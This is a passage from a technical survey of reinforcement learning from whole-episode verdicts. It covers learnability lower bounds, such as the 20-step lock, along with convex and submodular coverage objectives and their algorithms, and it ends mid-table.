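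Chatterji and colleagues ask whether ranked trajectories would allow faster learning. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, study the simplest ranking, a choice between two trajectories. They use the usual logistic model of preferences between clips, but with the trajectories' scores instead of summed rewards. As in the single-verdict model, the features need not be sums over steps, and the best policy may depend on the history. They prove √N regret for both known and unknown transitions.

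Comparing two excellent trajectories can still be informative, because only the difference between their scores matters. Suppose their scores are 5 and 4. Judged separately, they pass 99.3% and 98.2% of the time, and it would take about 760 verdicts on each for the difference to reach two standard errors. Judged side by side, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons would be enough. This assumes that the judge compares scores on the same scale as in single verdicts, which a real judge might not do.

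Pacchiano and colleagues measure regret in expected hidden score. By that measure, the four deterministic policies in the original gamble are equally good, even though one of them gets a "yes" 62.5% of the time.

An algorithm designed for single verdicts can't learn from comparisons by treating a win as its reward. It could win by pairing a good policy with a terrible one, and half of the episodes would go badly. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, prove that this approach always fails if the aim is for both policies to be good. They instead compare only policies that could still be the best given the data, and choose the pair whose difference is most uncertain.

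### Beyond a weighted list of features

Kausik and colleagues also replace the weighted features with a general class of reward functions. In their model, the judge has an internal state that the agent can't see, such as a reader's growing confidence that a text makes sense. The learner knows a class of possible rules for how this state depends on the history. The algorithm keeps every reward function and transition model that is still plausible, then plays the policy with the highest value under any of them.

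If S and A are again the numbers of states and actions, and feedback comes only at the end, the regret is

$$\tilde O\Big(\big(S\sqrt{HA}+\sqrt{d_E\,d_C}\big)\sqrt N\Big).$$

Here $d_C$ measures the size of the class of reward functions. The eluder dimension, $d_E$, is roughly the number of trajectories whose verdicts can still surprise the learner after it has seen the verdicts on earlier ones. The transition term stays small because the environment is still Markov, so the agent can learn what an action does in a given state once, instead of separately for every history.

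For d weighted features, both dimensions are about d. Kausik and colleagues report a better bound than Chatterji and colleagues, but it omits the constants for the steepness of the link between reward and verdict, so it doesn't show how regret depends on κ. Kausik and colleagues also prove that an algorithm restricted to memoryless policies can have regret that grows in proportion to N. In the original gamble, for example, a memoryless policy loses one success in every eight episodes, however long training lasts.

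Other papers study different kinds of data without assuming the weighted list. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) gives an optimistic algorithm that learns from comparisons and allows general classes of functions. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers learning from a fixed set of comparisons, where the reward for a whole trajectory can come from a class such as neural networks. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that explore large or infinite state spaces with only trajectory-level rewards. It requires the value functions to belong to a class of limited statistical complexity.

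These dimensions can be very large when the class of rules is broad. Outside the logistic model with a short list of features, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with their length. Ren and Xie identify conditions that prevent this growth when the agent learns from fixed data.

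## When do verdicts carry too little information to learn from?

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with one right action and one wrong one. The all-success verdict is the product of the 20 pass-or-fail results, so it is 1 only if every action is right. An agent that acts at random succeeds, on average, in one of every $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 episodes. Almost all of its episodes fail, and a failed episode with 19 right actions gets the same verdict as one with none.

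### A lock with 20 digits

Ren and Xie use this example to prove a limit on offline learning, in which a learner can't try actions itself and has only a fixed set of judged episodes. The state is just the step number, so the environment is deterministic and easy to predict. The learner lacks only the "code", the list of right actions. Its data are n episodes of random actions, each with a verdict.

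Take any two possible codes. They lead to the same verdict on every episode except the two that match one of the codes exactly. Unless the data include one of those two episodes, the learner can't tell the codes apart, and the chance that the data include one is at most $n\cdot 2^{1-H}$. A policy that gives the right action no more than an even chance at even one step succeeds at most half the time. Ren and Xie combine these facts to prove that, for every learner, some code leaves the expected success rate short of the best possible by at least

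$$\tfrac14\left(1-n\cdot 2^{1-H}\right).$$

With 20 steps and 262,144 episodes, this guarantees a shortfall of at least 1/8. The actual shortfall is much larger, because that many random episodes contain a success only 22% of the time. When they don't, the learner has to guess among about 800,000 remaining codes, so its policy fails about 78% of the time on average. Each extra step doubles the data required.

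Theories of offline learning usually measure how well the data cover what a good policy would do. A common measure, $C_{sa}$, divides how often the best policy visits each state and action at each step by how often that pair appears in the data at that step, and takes the largest ratio. In the lock, the best policy always takes the right action and the data contain it half the time, so $C_{sa}=2$ however long the task is. With a pass or fail for every step, one episode would reveal the whole code, because if an action fails, the other one must be right. If the verdict were the number of right actions, 20 suitably varied episodes would be enough to find the code.

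Under the all-success verdict, a right action affects the outcome only if the other 19 are right too, so the data have to cover whole trajectories. The best policy produces the winning trajectory every time, while random actions produce it on average once in $2^{20}$ episodes. The ratio between these probabilities is $2^{20}$, compared with 2 for a single action.

This is a worst case because the right action at one step gives no clue about the next, whereas the steps in real tasks are usually related. If a designer knew that only 1,000 codes were possible, an agent that could act for itself would need at most 1,000 attempts. The fixed data would still be of little use, since only about one random episode in 1,000 matches any of those codes, and a matching episode that fails rules out just that one code.

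### How much the outcome hides

Ren and Xie measure the difficulty with two coefficients. The first describes what the learner loses when step rewards are combined into an outcome. Let σ be the rule that combines them, μ the policy that produced the data, and $R(\tau;r)$ the outcome of trajectory τ if the step rewards are r. The reward process coefficient is

$$\kappa_\mu(\sigma)=\sup_{r\neq r'}\frac{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r_h-r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(R(\tau;r)-R(\tau;r'))^2\big]}.$$

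In words: take two candidate reward functions, divide the difference between their step rewards by the difference between their outcomes, and find the pair with the largest ratio. (The κ in the logistic model is a different quantity, which measures how flat the curve is.)

If two codes for the lock differ at every step, their step rewards differ by 1 at all $H$ steps, but their verdicts differ on only 2 of the $2^H$ episodes. The coefficient is therefore at least $H\cdot 2^{H-1}$, or about 10.5 million for 20 steps. If the verdict were the number of correct actions, the ratio for the same two codes would be 1.

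Ren and Xie show that the number of verdicts needed to recover step rewards to a given accuracy grows in proportion to this coefficient. But an agent may not need to recover them. In one of their examples, the outcome is the highest reward in the episode, and the last step always earns it. The outcome is always the same, so it carries no information about earlier rewards and the coefficient is infinite. Yet every policy that the data cover gets that same outcome, so knowing the earlier rewards would not help the agent.

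The second coefficient describes what the learner loses when it works backwards from the last step. Suppose the outcome from step h onwards is $\sigma_h(u,v)$, where u is the reward at step h and v is the outcome of the rest. If f is an estimate of the values at later steps, the backward calculation gives step h the value

$$(\mathcal T^\pi_r f)_h(s,a)=\sigma_h\big(r_h(s,a),\ \mathbb{E}[f_{h+1}(s',\pi)]\big),$$

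where s′ is the next state. The Bellman inverse coefficient, $\chi_\mu(\sigma)$, compares differences in step rewards with the differences that survive this calculation:

$$\chi_\mu(\sigma)=\sup_{\pi,f,\,r\neq r'}\frac{\sum_h\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r_h-r'_h)^2\big]}{\sum_h\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\big((\mathcal T^\pi_r f)_h-(\mathcal T^\pi_{r'} f)_h\big)^2\big]}.$$

For a plain sum, the coefficient is exactly 1 because a change in the reward changes the value by the same amount. Under the all-success rule, the reward is multiplied by the chance that all later steps succeed. If that chance is 1%, the gap between a right and a wrong action shrinks from 1 to 0.01. If the chance never falls below $v_{\min}$, the coefficient is at most $1/v_{\min}^2$. At the first of 20 steps, the coefficient can reach about 55 if the agent gets each of the 19 later steps right 90% of the time, and about 275 billion if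 it gets each right half the time.

### Rules with a polynomial guarantee

If both coefficients are moderate, learning from outcomes is feasible. Ren and Xie give an algorithm that fits step rewards so that their combined outcomes match the verdicts, and fits a value function to those rewards. It is deliberately pessimistic about actions that the data cover poorly. Ignoring logarithms and approximation errors, it comes within ε of the best policy after a number of episodes on the order of

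$$\frac{V_{\max}^4L^2\big(\kappa_\mu(\sigma)\,H^2C_{sa}+\chi_\mu(\sigma)\,H^4\big)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible outcome and L limits how sharply the rule can react to a step reward. The bound is polynomial in the length of the task only if the two coefficients are.

The learner must know the rule σ, though not which actions earn which rewards. Its candidate reward functions must include the true one, and its candidate value functions must be rich enough for the backward calculation. The rule must also have the form

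$$\sigma_h(u,v)=a_h(u)\,v+b_h(u),\qquad 0\le a_h(u)\le 1,$$

where $a_h$ and $b_h$ have no sudden jumps. The rule has to be a straight line in v because only then can the learner replace the many possible continuations with their average.

This is the form of a reward with a changing discount factor, which can express "all steps correct" but not "same units" unless the state records the units. The lock therefore shows that a verdict can be easy to express as a reward and still take exponentially many episodes to learn. The appendix to the paper compares several rules:

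| Rule | $\sigma_h(u,v)$ | Does the guarantee apply? | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $u+v$ | yes | a modest extra cost |
| All-success | $uv$ | yes | both coefficients can grow exponentially |
| Game over | $u+v$ if $u>0$, otherwise $u$ | no, because the rule jumps at 0 | the outcome hides when the run failed |
| Exponential utility | $e^{\lambda u}v$ | only if $\lambda u\le 0$ | can also need exponentially many episodes |
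| Maximum | $\max(u,v)$ | no, because it bends in v | lower rewards can leave no trace |

Under the game-over rule, rewards stop counting after the first one that is zero or negative. A run that earns 1, 1 and −1 and then ends has an outcome of 1, and so does a ten-step run that earns 0.1 at every step. A smoothed version of the rule can meet the conditions.

When the verdict is a plain sum of step rewards, learning from one noisy total per episode takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, compared with $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ when the learner sees each step's reward.

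### When the agent chooses its own episodes

An agent that explores for itself can avoid repeating failed codes, but this helps little with the lock. Trying the codes one by one takes 524,288 attempts on average, half as many as acting at random.

Verdicts that are sums of step rewards are easier to learn from. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* proves that an exploring agent can learn from noisy totals in a number of episodes on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$, multiplied by a measure of the complexity of its candidate functions. The coverability coefficient, $C_{\text{cov}}$, measures how well the best single data distribution covers all the policies under consideration, in the worst case. The bound is only about H times larger than the one for step rewards.

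But the paper also constructs a problem in which even the sum of two rewards gives the agent almost no information. The agent has to find a secret direction in d-dimensional space by choosing guesses from a long list. Let x be the alignment between the guess and the secret direction, which is 1 for the right answer and at most 2/3 for every other direction on the list. The first step has an average reward of $\tfrac13\big(1+x+\max(x-\tfrac23,0)\big)$, and the second has an average reward of $\tfrac13(1-x)$.

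| Alignment | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

With step rewards, the agent can see whether a guess is close and learns a good policy in roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. When the agent sees only the total, the informative parts cancel and every wrong guess looks the same. The list can contain about 640 million directions when d is 100, and both its size and the number of episodes needed grow exponentially with d. An additive verdict can therefore also carry too little information. This is consistent with the upper bound, because $C_{\text{cov}}$ grows with the list too.

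A second example from the paper shows how an agent can get stuck if it fits a reward model first and then plans with it. The agent has one choice that matters, between actions A and B, and two candidate reward models. The true model gives totals of 0.40 for A and 0.39 for B, while the false one gives 0.38 and 0.39. As long as the agent takes B, both models fit the data perfectly. If the fitting step happens to pick the false model, the agent keeps taking B and never collects the evidence that would correct it. The paper's algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward model and the value function together, favoring combinations that predict a high value.

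### Goals without a deadline

In the lock, the agent knows how the environment works but not which actions pass. For some goals written in temporal logic, an agent can know the rule and recognise every event and still have no guarantee of learning. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies goals for runs that never end, such as "eventually reach the target" or "always stay safe".

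They look for a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that the learner will, with high probability, find a near-optimal policy after a number of samples that depends only on the required accuracy and confidence and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that this guarantee is possible only for formulas that can always be decided within some fixed number of steps, such as "use metric units in the first two parts". This rules out "eventually" and "always" goals.

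Their simplest counterexample has two actions. One leads to the target with probability p at each attempt, and the other leads to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise, nothing happens. An agent that always picks the right action reaches the target sooner or later, but it can't tell the actions apart until one of them has an effect. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

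samples. For 95% confidence, that is 22 samples if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no fixed number is always enough. Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms, and the number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell.

A deadline removes the problem. If the agent has only 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the right action reaches the target in one run out of 10,000, so choosing the wrong action barely lowers the chance of reaching it. An episode with a fixed number of steps always has such a deadline. Knowing a lower limit on the environment's transition probabilities also solves the problem, because it limits how long the agent may have to wait for evidence.

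*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a more general condition, which is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. A goal is learnable if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for any ε > 0 there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. If a program can also compute the scores to any desired accuracy, the learning algorithm is computable too.

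Discounted reward machines satisfy this condition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the total. The proof cuts the run off at this point, treats each possible history as a state and gives a single reward at the end. With ten combinations of state and action, there are up to $10^{66}$ histories. "Learnable" here means only that some finite number of samples is enough. A practical algorithm would track the machine's state rather than the full history.

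The same condition covers several discounted versions of temporal logic goals, but discounting changes the agent's objective. If the agent earns 1 for reaching the target and p is one in a million, discounting with γ = 0.99 lowers the value of the right action in the counterexample from 1 to about 0.0001.

### Ways to get more information

The simplest remedy for the lock is partial credit. Suppose the overseer divides the 20 steps into equal segments and reports whether each segment is completely right. The table shows the average number of random episodes needed for every segment to pass at least once.

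| Segments | Steps per segment | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 10 | about 1,540 |
| 4 | 5 | about 66 |
| 10 | 2 | about 11 |

A single cut in the trajectory removes more than 99.8% of the work. Du and colleagues found a similar exponential benefit for logistic verdicts. In Liu and colleagues' version, the algorithm receives each trajectory before it chooses how many segments to submit for judgement, so it could submit many short segments early in training and fewer once success is common.

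The agent can use the partial verdicts to learn which actions are right while still maximising the chance that every segment passes. Maximising the number of passed segments instead could favour the wrong policy, as the additive fit did.

An overseer could also point out the first mistake. An agent that chooses its own actions would then need at most 20 episodes to find the code, since it can correct at least one more step after each report. This feedback would help much less with fixed random data, because an episode reveals something about the last step only if the first 19 are right, and only one random episode in 524,288 meets that condition.

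A curriculum has a similar effect. The agent first learns a one-step version of the task, then a two-step version, and so on. At each stage it has only one new action to find, so 20 episodes are again enough. This requires that the judge be willing to assess the short versions and that actions that pass in a short version also pass in the full one. The second condition can fail when parts of the task must agree with each other. For example, an agent can't learn to keep units consistent across a report by writing one-part reports.

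The agent can also start near success. If the task starts with the first 19 steps done correctly, the agent needs one attempt to find the last action. The starting point can then move back one step at a time until the agent starts from the beginning. Because the agent has already learned the later steps, its chance of completing the task stays high, which keeps $\chi_\mu(\sigma)$ small. The method needs a source of correct beginnings and a way to put the environment into those states, such as a simulator that can restore a saved position.

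Demonstrations can supply those beginnings. In the lock, one successful demonstration reveals the entire code. In a random environment, copying a single run may not be enough, but demonstrations still improve the data. If 1% of the episodes in a fixed data set come from an expert who always succeeds, about one episode in 100 is a success, however many steps the task has.

Imperfect demonstrations can also help if the agent learns to imitate them before it trains on verdicts. If it then practises the 20-step task in batches of 64 episodes, a batch with no successes provides no signal for a policy gradient, because every episode gets the same verdict.

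| Chance of getting each step right | Episodes that succeed | Batches with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.006% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 5% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 52% |
| 90% | 12% | over 99.9% |

An agent that starts at 90% accuracy per step gets about eight successes per batch and can improve from there. But the same accuracy on a 100-step task produces one success in about 38,000 episodes, so longer tasks need better demonstrations or some partial credit as well.

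## How can an agent optimise verdicts about variety and coverage?

An agent that faces the 20-step lock learns nothing from a nearly perfect episode, but verdicts about variety and coverage usually score an episode that covers half the ground higher than one that covers a tenth of it. The overseer can often write down the rule, for example "visit as many different places as possible". Finding a good policy is still difficult because the value of a visit depends on where the agent has already been. Many researchers make the problem tractable by scoring a policy's average visits over many episodes, but a policy can have ideal averages and still fail every episode.

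### Scoring average visits

For episodes of H steps, we can write a policy's occupancy measure without discounting, as the expected share of time spent on each state and action:

$$d_\pi(s,a)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}P_\pi(s_h=s,\ a_h=a).$$

If the reward depends only on the state and action, the expected return is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\Big]=H\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a),$$

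which is linear in the occupancy measure. Doubling the time that an agent spends on a state and action doubles what they contribute to the return.

Convex reinforcement learning replaces this linear function with a curved one, $f(d_\pi)$. To encourage exploration, a designer can maximise the entropy of the visits, $-\sum_s d(s)\log d(s)$, which is highest when the agent divides its time equally between all states. To train an agent to imitate an expert, a designer can minimise the distance between the agent's visits and the expert's. (Entropy is concave, but maximising a concave function is the same as minimising a convex one with the sign changed.)

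Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021) that no fixed reward on states and actions can express some of these goals. Any fixed reward has at least one optimal deterministic policy, but some goals require random choices. For example, a drone might need to divide its time equally between sites A and B. If the reward is higher at A, the drone maximises it by staying there. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including one that never leaves A.

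### Using the gradient as a reward

A changing reward can solve the problem. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, build up a mixture of policies. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy from the mixture and follows it to the end. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It estimates how often the current mixture visits each state.
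2. It sets the reward for each state to the gradient of the objective at those frequencies. For entropy this is $-\log d(s)-1$, so rarely visited states pay the most.
3. It uses a standard algorithm to find a policy that maximises this reward.
4. It adds the policy to the mixture with a small weight η and multiplies the other weights by 1 − η.

Suppose the drone's current mixture spends 80% of its time at A. The reward is then −0.78 at A and 0.61 at B, so the new policy stays at B. With η = 0.1, A's share falls to 72% after one update and 47% after five, at which point the reward becomes higher at A. The shares then stay close to one half.

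This is the Frank-Wolfe method from convex optimisation. It works here because entropy is a concave function of the occupancy measure, and mixing two policies mixes their occupancy measures in the same proportions. Adjusting the policy's action probabilities directly could leave the agent stuck at a suboptimal policy, because entropy is not concave in those probabilities. Hazan and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the gap to the best value to 1 − η times its previous size, apart from small errors.

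Their guarantee requires many rounds. The slope of the entropy becomes infinite for a state that the agent never visits, so they use a smoothed version. The number of rounds then grows in proportion to $|S|/\varepsilon^2$ for |S| states and accuracy ε. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, their formula gives about 25 million rounds. In experiments on three simulated control tasks, however, the agents learned to reach most of the accessible states within a small number of rounds. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) applies similar updates to several agents at once and proves that this speeds up convergence.

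### A game between costs and policies

Zahavy and colleagues interpret this kind of algorithm as a game. A convex function is the highest of its tangents at every point, which allows them to write the problem as

$$\min_{d} f(d)=\min_{d}\max_{\lambda}\big[\lambda\cdot d-f^*(\lambda)\big].$$

One player chooses λ, a penalty for each state and action, and the other chooses a policy that keeps the total penalty low. The term $f^*(\lambda)$ sets the height of the tangent with slope λ. When λ is fixed, the policy player has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ. If both players use algorithms with low regret, the average of the chosen policies approaches the solution, and the error after K rounds is on the order of $1/\sqrt K$.

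Hazan and colleagues' method is the case in which the cost player always plays the gradient at the average of past visits and the policy player solves each problem completely. Zahavy and colleagues show that the policy player can instead take a single learning step per round. If the cost player knows the true visit frequencies, this reduces the data required from the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

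The game also shows why the agent must keep the average of its policies. When the drone divides its time equally, the final costs are the same at both sites, so a new agent trained only on those costs could divide its time between them in any way.

*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) trains a single policy instead of a mixture. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f(d_\pi)$ equals the ordinary policy gradient for a reward equal to the derivative of f at the current occupancy measure. The agent re-estimates its occupancy measure as it learns and updates the reward accordingly. This works for any differentiable function, but the agent may find only a local optimum if the function isn't convex.

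### The overseer sees one episode

All of these methods have the wrong objective for many verdicts. The drone's final mixture contains two policies, "stay at A" and "stay at B", with roughly equal weights. Its visits are almost even on average, but each flight covers only one site. An overseer who wants every flight to inspect both sites will reject all of these flights, but would accept every flight by a drone that switched sites halfway through. The switching drone's occupancy over sites is the same as an even mixture's, so no function of that occupancy can distinguish the two.

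*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a gap between infinite and finite trials. If d is the record of visits in one episode, convex reinforcement learning optimises $F(\mathbb{E}[d])$, while an overseer who judges each episode cares about $\mathbb{E}[F(d)]$. These are equal when F is linear, so the distinction doesn't arise for ordinary rewards. When F is concave, as entropy is, $F(\mathbb{E}[d])$ is at least as high as $\mathbb{E}[F(d)]$. The even mixture, for example, has an entropy of 0.69 on average visits but 0 on every flight.

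Mutti and colleagues also bound the loss from optimising the average. If the overseer pools the visits from n episodes of T steps before judging them, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4T/\delta)}{n}},$$

where S is the number of states and L limits how sharply F reacts to a change in visits. An overseer who assesses a fleet's coverage over a whole year can therefore use average visits quite safely. For one who judges each flight, n = 1, and the bound offers little protection.

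### Why one episode can require memory

Memory never helps when the objective depends only on average visits across episodes. For every history-dependent policy with occupancy measure $d$, the Markov policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/d(s)$ has the same occupancy measure. (In episodes of fixed length, this probability must be calculated separately for each step.) Memory can help when the objective scores the visits within a single episode.

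In one test, Mutti and colleagues used two states and an expert who spent one third of the time in one and two thirds in the other. A smaller version shows what memory adds. Suppose an agent makes three visits, each to A or B. Chance determines the first two, with equal probabilities, and the agent chooses the third. It should match an expert who visits A once and B twice. The last column measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_s d(s)\log\frac{d(s)}{d_E(s)}$, where $d$ is the agent's record, $d_E$ is the expert's, and lower values are better.

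| Third visit | Average share of visits to A | Episodes that match the expert | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 33% | 50% | 0.159 |
| Whichever site the agent is not at | 50% | 50% | 0.116 |
| A after two visits to B, otherwise B | 42% | 75% | 0.058 |

"Always B" hits the average visit target exactly but matches the expert in only half the episodes. The last policy misses that target but matches the expert whenever a match is possible. It needs memory because an agent at B must know whether its first visit was to A or B. The policy in the second row has the lowest average divergence of any Markov policy, but that is still twice the last policy's divergence.

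In the original 12-step task, the policy optimised for single episodes matched the expert exactly in all 1,000 runs, while the policy optimised for average visits sometimes did not. An exploration task with three states and six steps gave a similar result. The single-episode policy always divided its visits equally, but the average-visits policy, which chose randomly in all three states, often did not.

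Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, prove that for the entropy of a single episode, some deterministic history-dependent policy is always optimal, but finding it is NP-hard. They found the best policies by treating each possible history as a separate state, which is practical only for short episodes. The amount of data needed is a smaller obstacle than computation. If F is a weighted list of known features, the algorithm that Chatterji and colleagues designed for yes-or-no verdicts can be adapted to achieve √N regret, provided that a separate method solves the planning problem.

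### Diminishing returns

Many coverage verdicts have a structure that makes the single-episode problem more manageable. A verdict F on the set of visited places is submodular if a new place v never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one:

$$F(A\cup\{v\})-F(A)\ \ge\ F(B\cup\{v\})-F(B)\qquad\text{whenever } A\subseteq B.$$

The difference on each side is the marginal gain of v. The drone survey of gorilla nests from the first section has this property.

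Prajapat and colleagues also study a task in which an agent collects items from several groups, and each group i has a quota $d_i$:

$$F(\tau)=\sum_i \min\big(|\tau\cap g_i|,\ d_i\big).$$

Here $|\tau\cap g_i|$ is the number of items collected from group i. Suppose the quotas are two bananas and one apple, and the agent has five steps. Bananas lie close together, so the agent can collect one per step, but reaching and collecting an apple takes three steps.

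| Route | Marginal gain at each step | Verdict | Reward of 1 per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bananas | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Two bananas, then an apple | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 |

With a fixed reward of 1 per item, the agent collects five bananas. A higher reward for apples would correct this, but on a map where apples are close together, the agent would collect too many of them.

Prajapat and colleagues use the policy gradient from the first section, which counts only later gains, in an algorithm called submodular policy optimisation (SubPO). The gradient is

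$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i}\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big(\sum_{j\ge i}F(s_{j+1}\mid\tau_{0:j})-b(\tau_{0:i})\Big)\right],$$

where $F(s\mid\tau)$ is the marginal gain of s after the partial trajectory τ, and b is a baseline that may depend on the past. On the banana route, the third action gets a credit of 0, since nothing that follows adds to the verdict. On the other route, the third action is the first step towards the apple and gets a credit of 1. The formula gives the correct gradient for any verdict on the set of visits, whether or not it is submodular.

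### What an algorithm can guarantee

Following the right gradient doesn't ensure a good final policy. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best submodular score, even 1%. If the best score is OPT, the most such an algorithm can guarantee is roughly OPT / log OPT. This holds even when every action has a predictable result and a Markov policy is therefore optimal, so the difficulty is in choosing a route rather than remembering it. The proof uses the submodular orienteering problem, in which a traveller with a limited budget looks for the most valuable path through a network.

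The guarantee improves if the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Prajapat and colleagues define an ε-bandit process, in which each action leads to its own target state regardless of where the agent starts, except for a small chance of landing somewhere else. In this setting, a version of the Frank-Wolfe method guarantees a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best score, about 63%, and any point where the gradient method converges gives at least half of the best score. Few coverage tasks satisfy this condition, because drones and robots have to travel between locations.

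Another guarantee depends on how much returns can diminish. The curvature c is the largest fraction of a visit's value that other visits can remove. For general processes, Prajapat and colleagues prove that SubPO reaches at least 1 − c of the best score if the policy stores separate probabilities for each state. If a visit always keeps at least 70% of its value, c is at most 0.3 and the guarantee is at least 70%. In the item task, a third banana adds nothing, so c is 1 and the guarantee is zero. The same is true of a survey in which earlier visits can completely cover a location.

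The same guarantee holds for an agent that ignores diminishing returns and maximises the sum of what each visit would be worth by itself. When c is 0.3, every episode's verdict lies between 70% and 100% of that sum. The agent's average verdict is therefore at least 70% of the highest achievable average sum, and so at least 70% of the best achievable average verdict. The theorem gives no reason to prefer marginal gains to additive rewards, so the evidence for marginal gains is experimental.

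### Marginal gains in practice

Prajapat and colleagues compared SubPO with an agent that received this plain sum as its reward. The additive agent could earn the full value of its surroundings again at every step, and it often stopped moving. In the gorilla survey, the drone stayed over an area with many nests. A simulated four-legged robot stood still, and a racing car with 700 steps to complete a track of 13 turns stayed near the start. When rewarded with marginal gains instead, the drone surveyed new areas, the robot walked and the car learned to drive round the track.

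One simple additive reward clearly fails in these cases, but others might work. Prajapat and colleagues note that other rewards could train the car in the standard way.

SubPO was also tested with and without memory. In the item task, 10% of moves were random, so the agent couldn't rely on a fixed plan. Across ten environments with 20 runs each, agents with memory did slightly better. The difference was larger in a building with two rooms joined by a corridor. A Markov policy that uses the step number can explore both rooms, but agents without memory mostly learned to explore only one, while agents with memory learned to explore both. Memory can therefore help an agent find a good policy even when that policy doesn't need memory.

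*Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (Anand, Banerjee and Ali, 2025) removes redundant states from each recorded episode before computing the gradient. A state is redundant if it adds little to the episode's score once the agent has visited another state that the algorithm keeps. Each round of pruning removes about 65% of the states still under consideration. The table gives average scores over 100 runs.

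| Task | SubPO | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Network, each node counts once | 119.3 | 129.8 |
| Network, repeat visits count | 54.5 | 77.4 |
| Entropy-based, joint measure | 171.2 | 237.8 |
| Entropy-based, sum over states | 379.1 | 386.2 |

The largest relative gain, 42%, came from the network task in which repeat visits count. That task's score is an ordinary sum, so the gain can't come from better handling of diminishing returns. On the four-legged robot, pruning raised coverage by less than 1%, from 2,612 to 2,636. Anand and colleagues say in their conclusion that the method achieves a constant-factor guarantee under simplified assumptions, but they prove theorems only about its running time, the hardness of the problem and the gradient for complete episodes.

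### A sequence of ordinary problems for a single episode

De Santi, Prajapat and Krause (2024), in *Global Reinforcement Learning*, bring back the idea of solving a sequence of ordinary problems, but apply it to verdicts on single episodes. They assume that the agent knows the verdict and the transition probabilities. In the deterministic case, their algorithm starts with a trajectory X and finds additive rewards x such that

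$$F(Y)\ \ge\ F(X)+x(Y)-x(X)$$

for every other trajectory Y, where x(Y) is the total reward along Y. If Y earns at least as much as X under these rewards, its verdict is also at least as high. The algorithm therefore solves the ordinary problem, moves to the best trajectory and calculates new rewards there.

If the agent starts with the five-banana route, suitable rewards are 1 for each of the first two bananas, 0 for the other three, 1 for the nearest apple and 0 for any other apple. The best route under these rewards collects the first two bananas and the apple, which raises the verdict from 2 to 3. The additive rewards need to be accurate only for the current route, as long as they never overstate how much any other route would improve the verdict.

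This method also covers verdicts with increasing returns, which De Santi and colleagues call supermodular. Under the rule "both steps must be correct", for example, a correct second step is worth something only if the first was correct. Any verdict on a set of visits is the sum of a submodular part and a supermodular part, and the algorithm works whenever a designer can supply both. De Santi and colleagues also prove that every single-episode problem in convex reinforcement learning can be written as such a sum. How close the algorithm gets to the best policy depends on the curvature, and the earlier hardness result still applies to arbitrary verdicts.

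### When old visits stop mattering

Some coverage verdicts require only a short memory. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a team of drones monitoring traffic. After a drone observes a road, the value of new information about that road drops to zero, then recovers to a fraction $1-e^{-\beta\ell}$ of its full value after ℓ steps.

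They define the pre-window curvature, $c_m$, as the largest fraction of a visit's marginal gain that visits more than m steps ago can remove. For the traffic task, $c_m=e^{-\beta(m+1)}$ as long as m is shorter than the episode. A single drone that remembers its last m positions can achieve at least $1-c_m$ of the best score. For a team, the algorithm plans one drone at a time and counts only what each route adds to those already planned. It guarantees a fraction $(1-c_m)/(2-c_m)$, minus a small estimation error. These are the values for β = 0.4:

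| Steps remembered | Pre-window curvature | Guarantee for one drone | Guarantee for a team |
|---|---|---|---|
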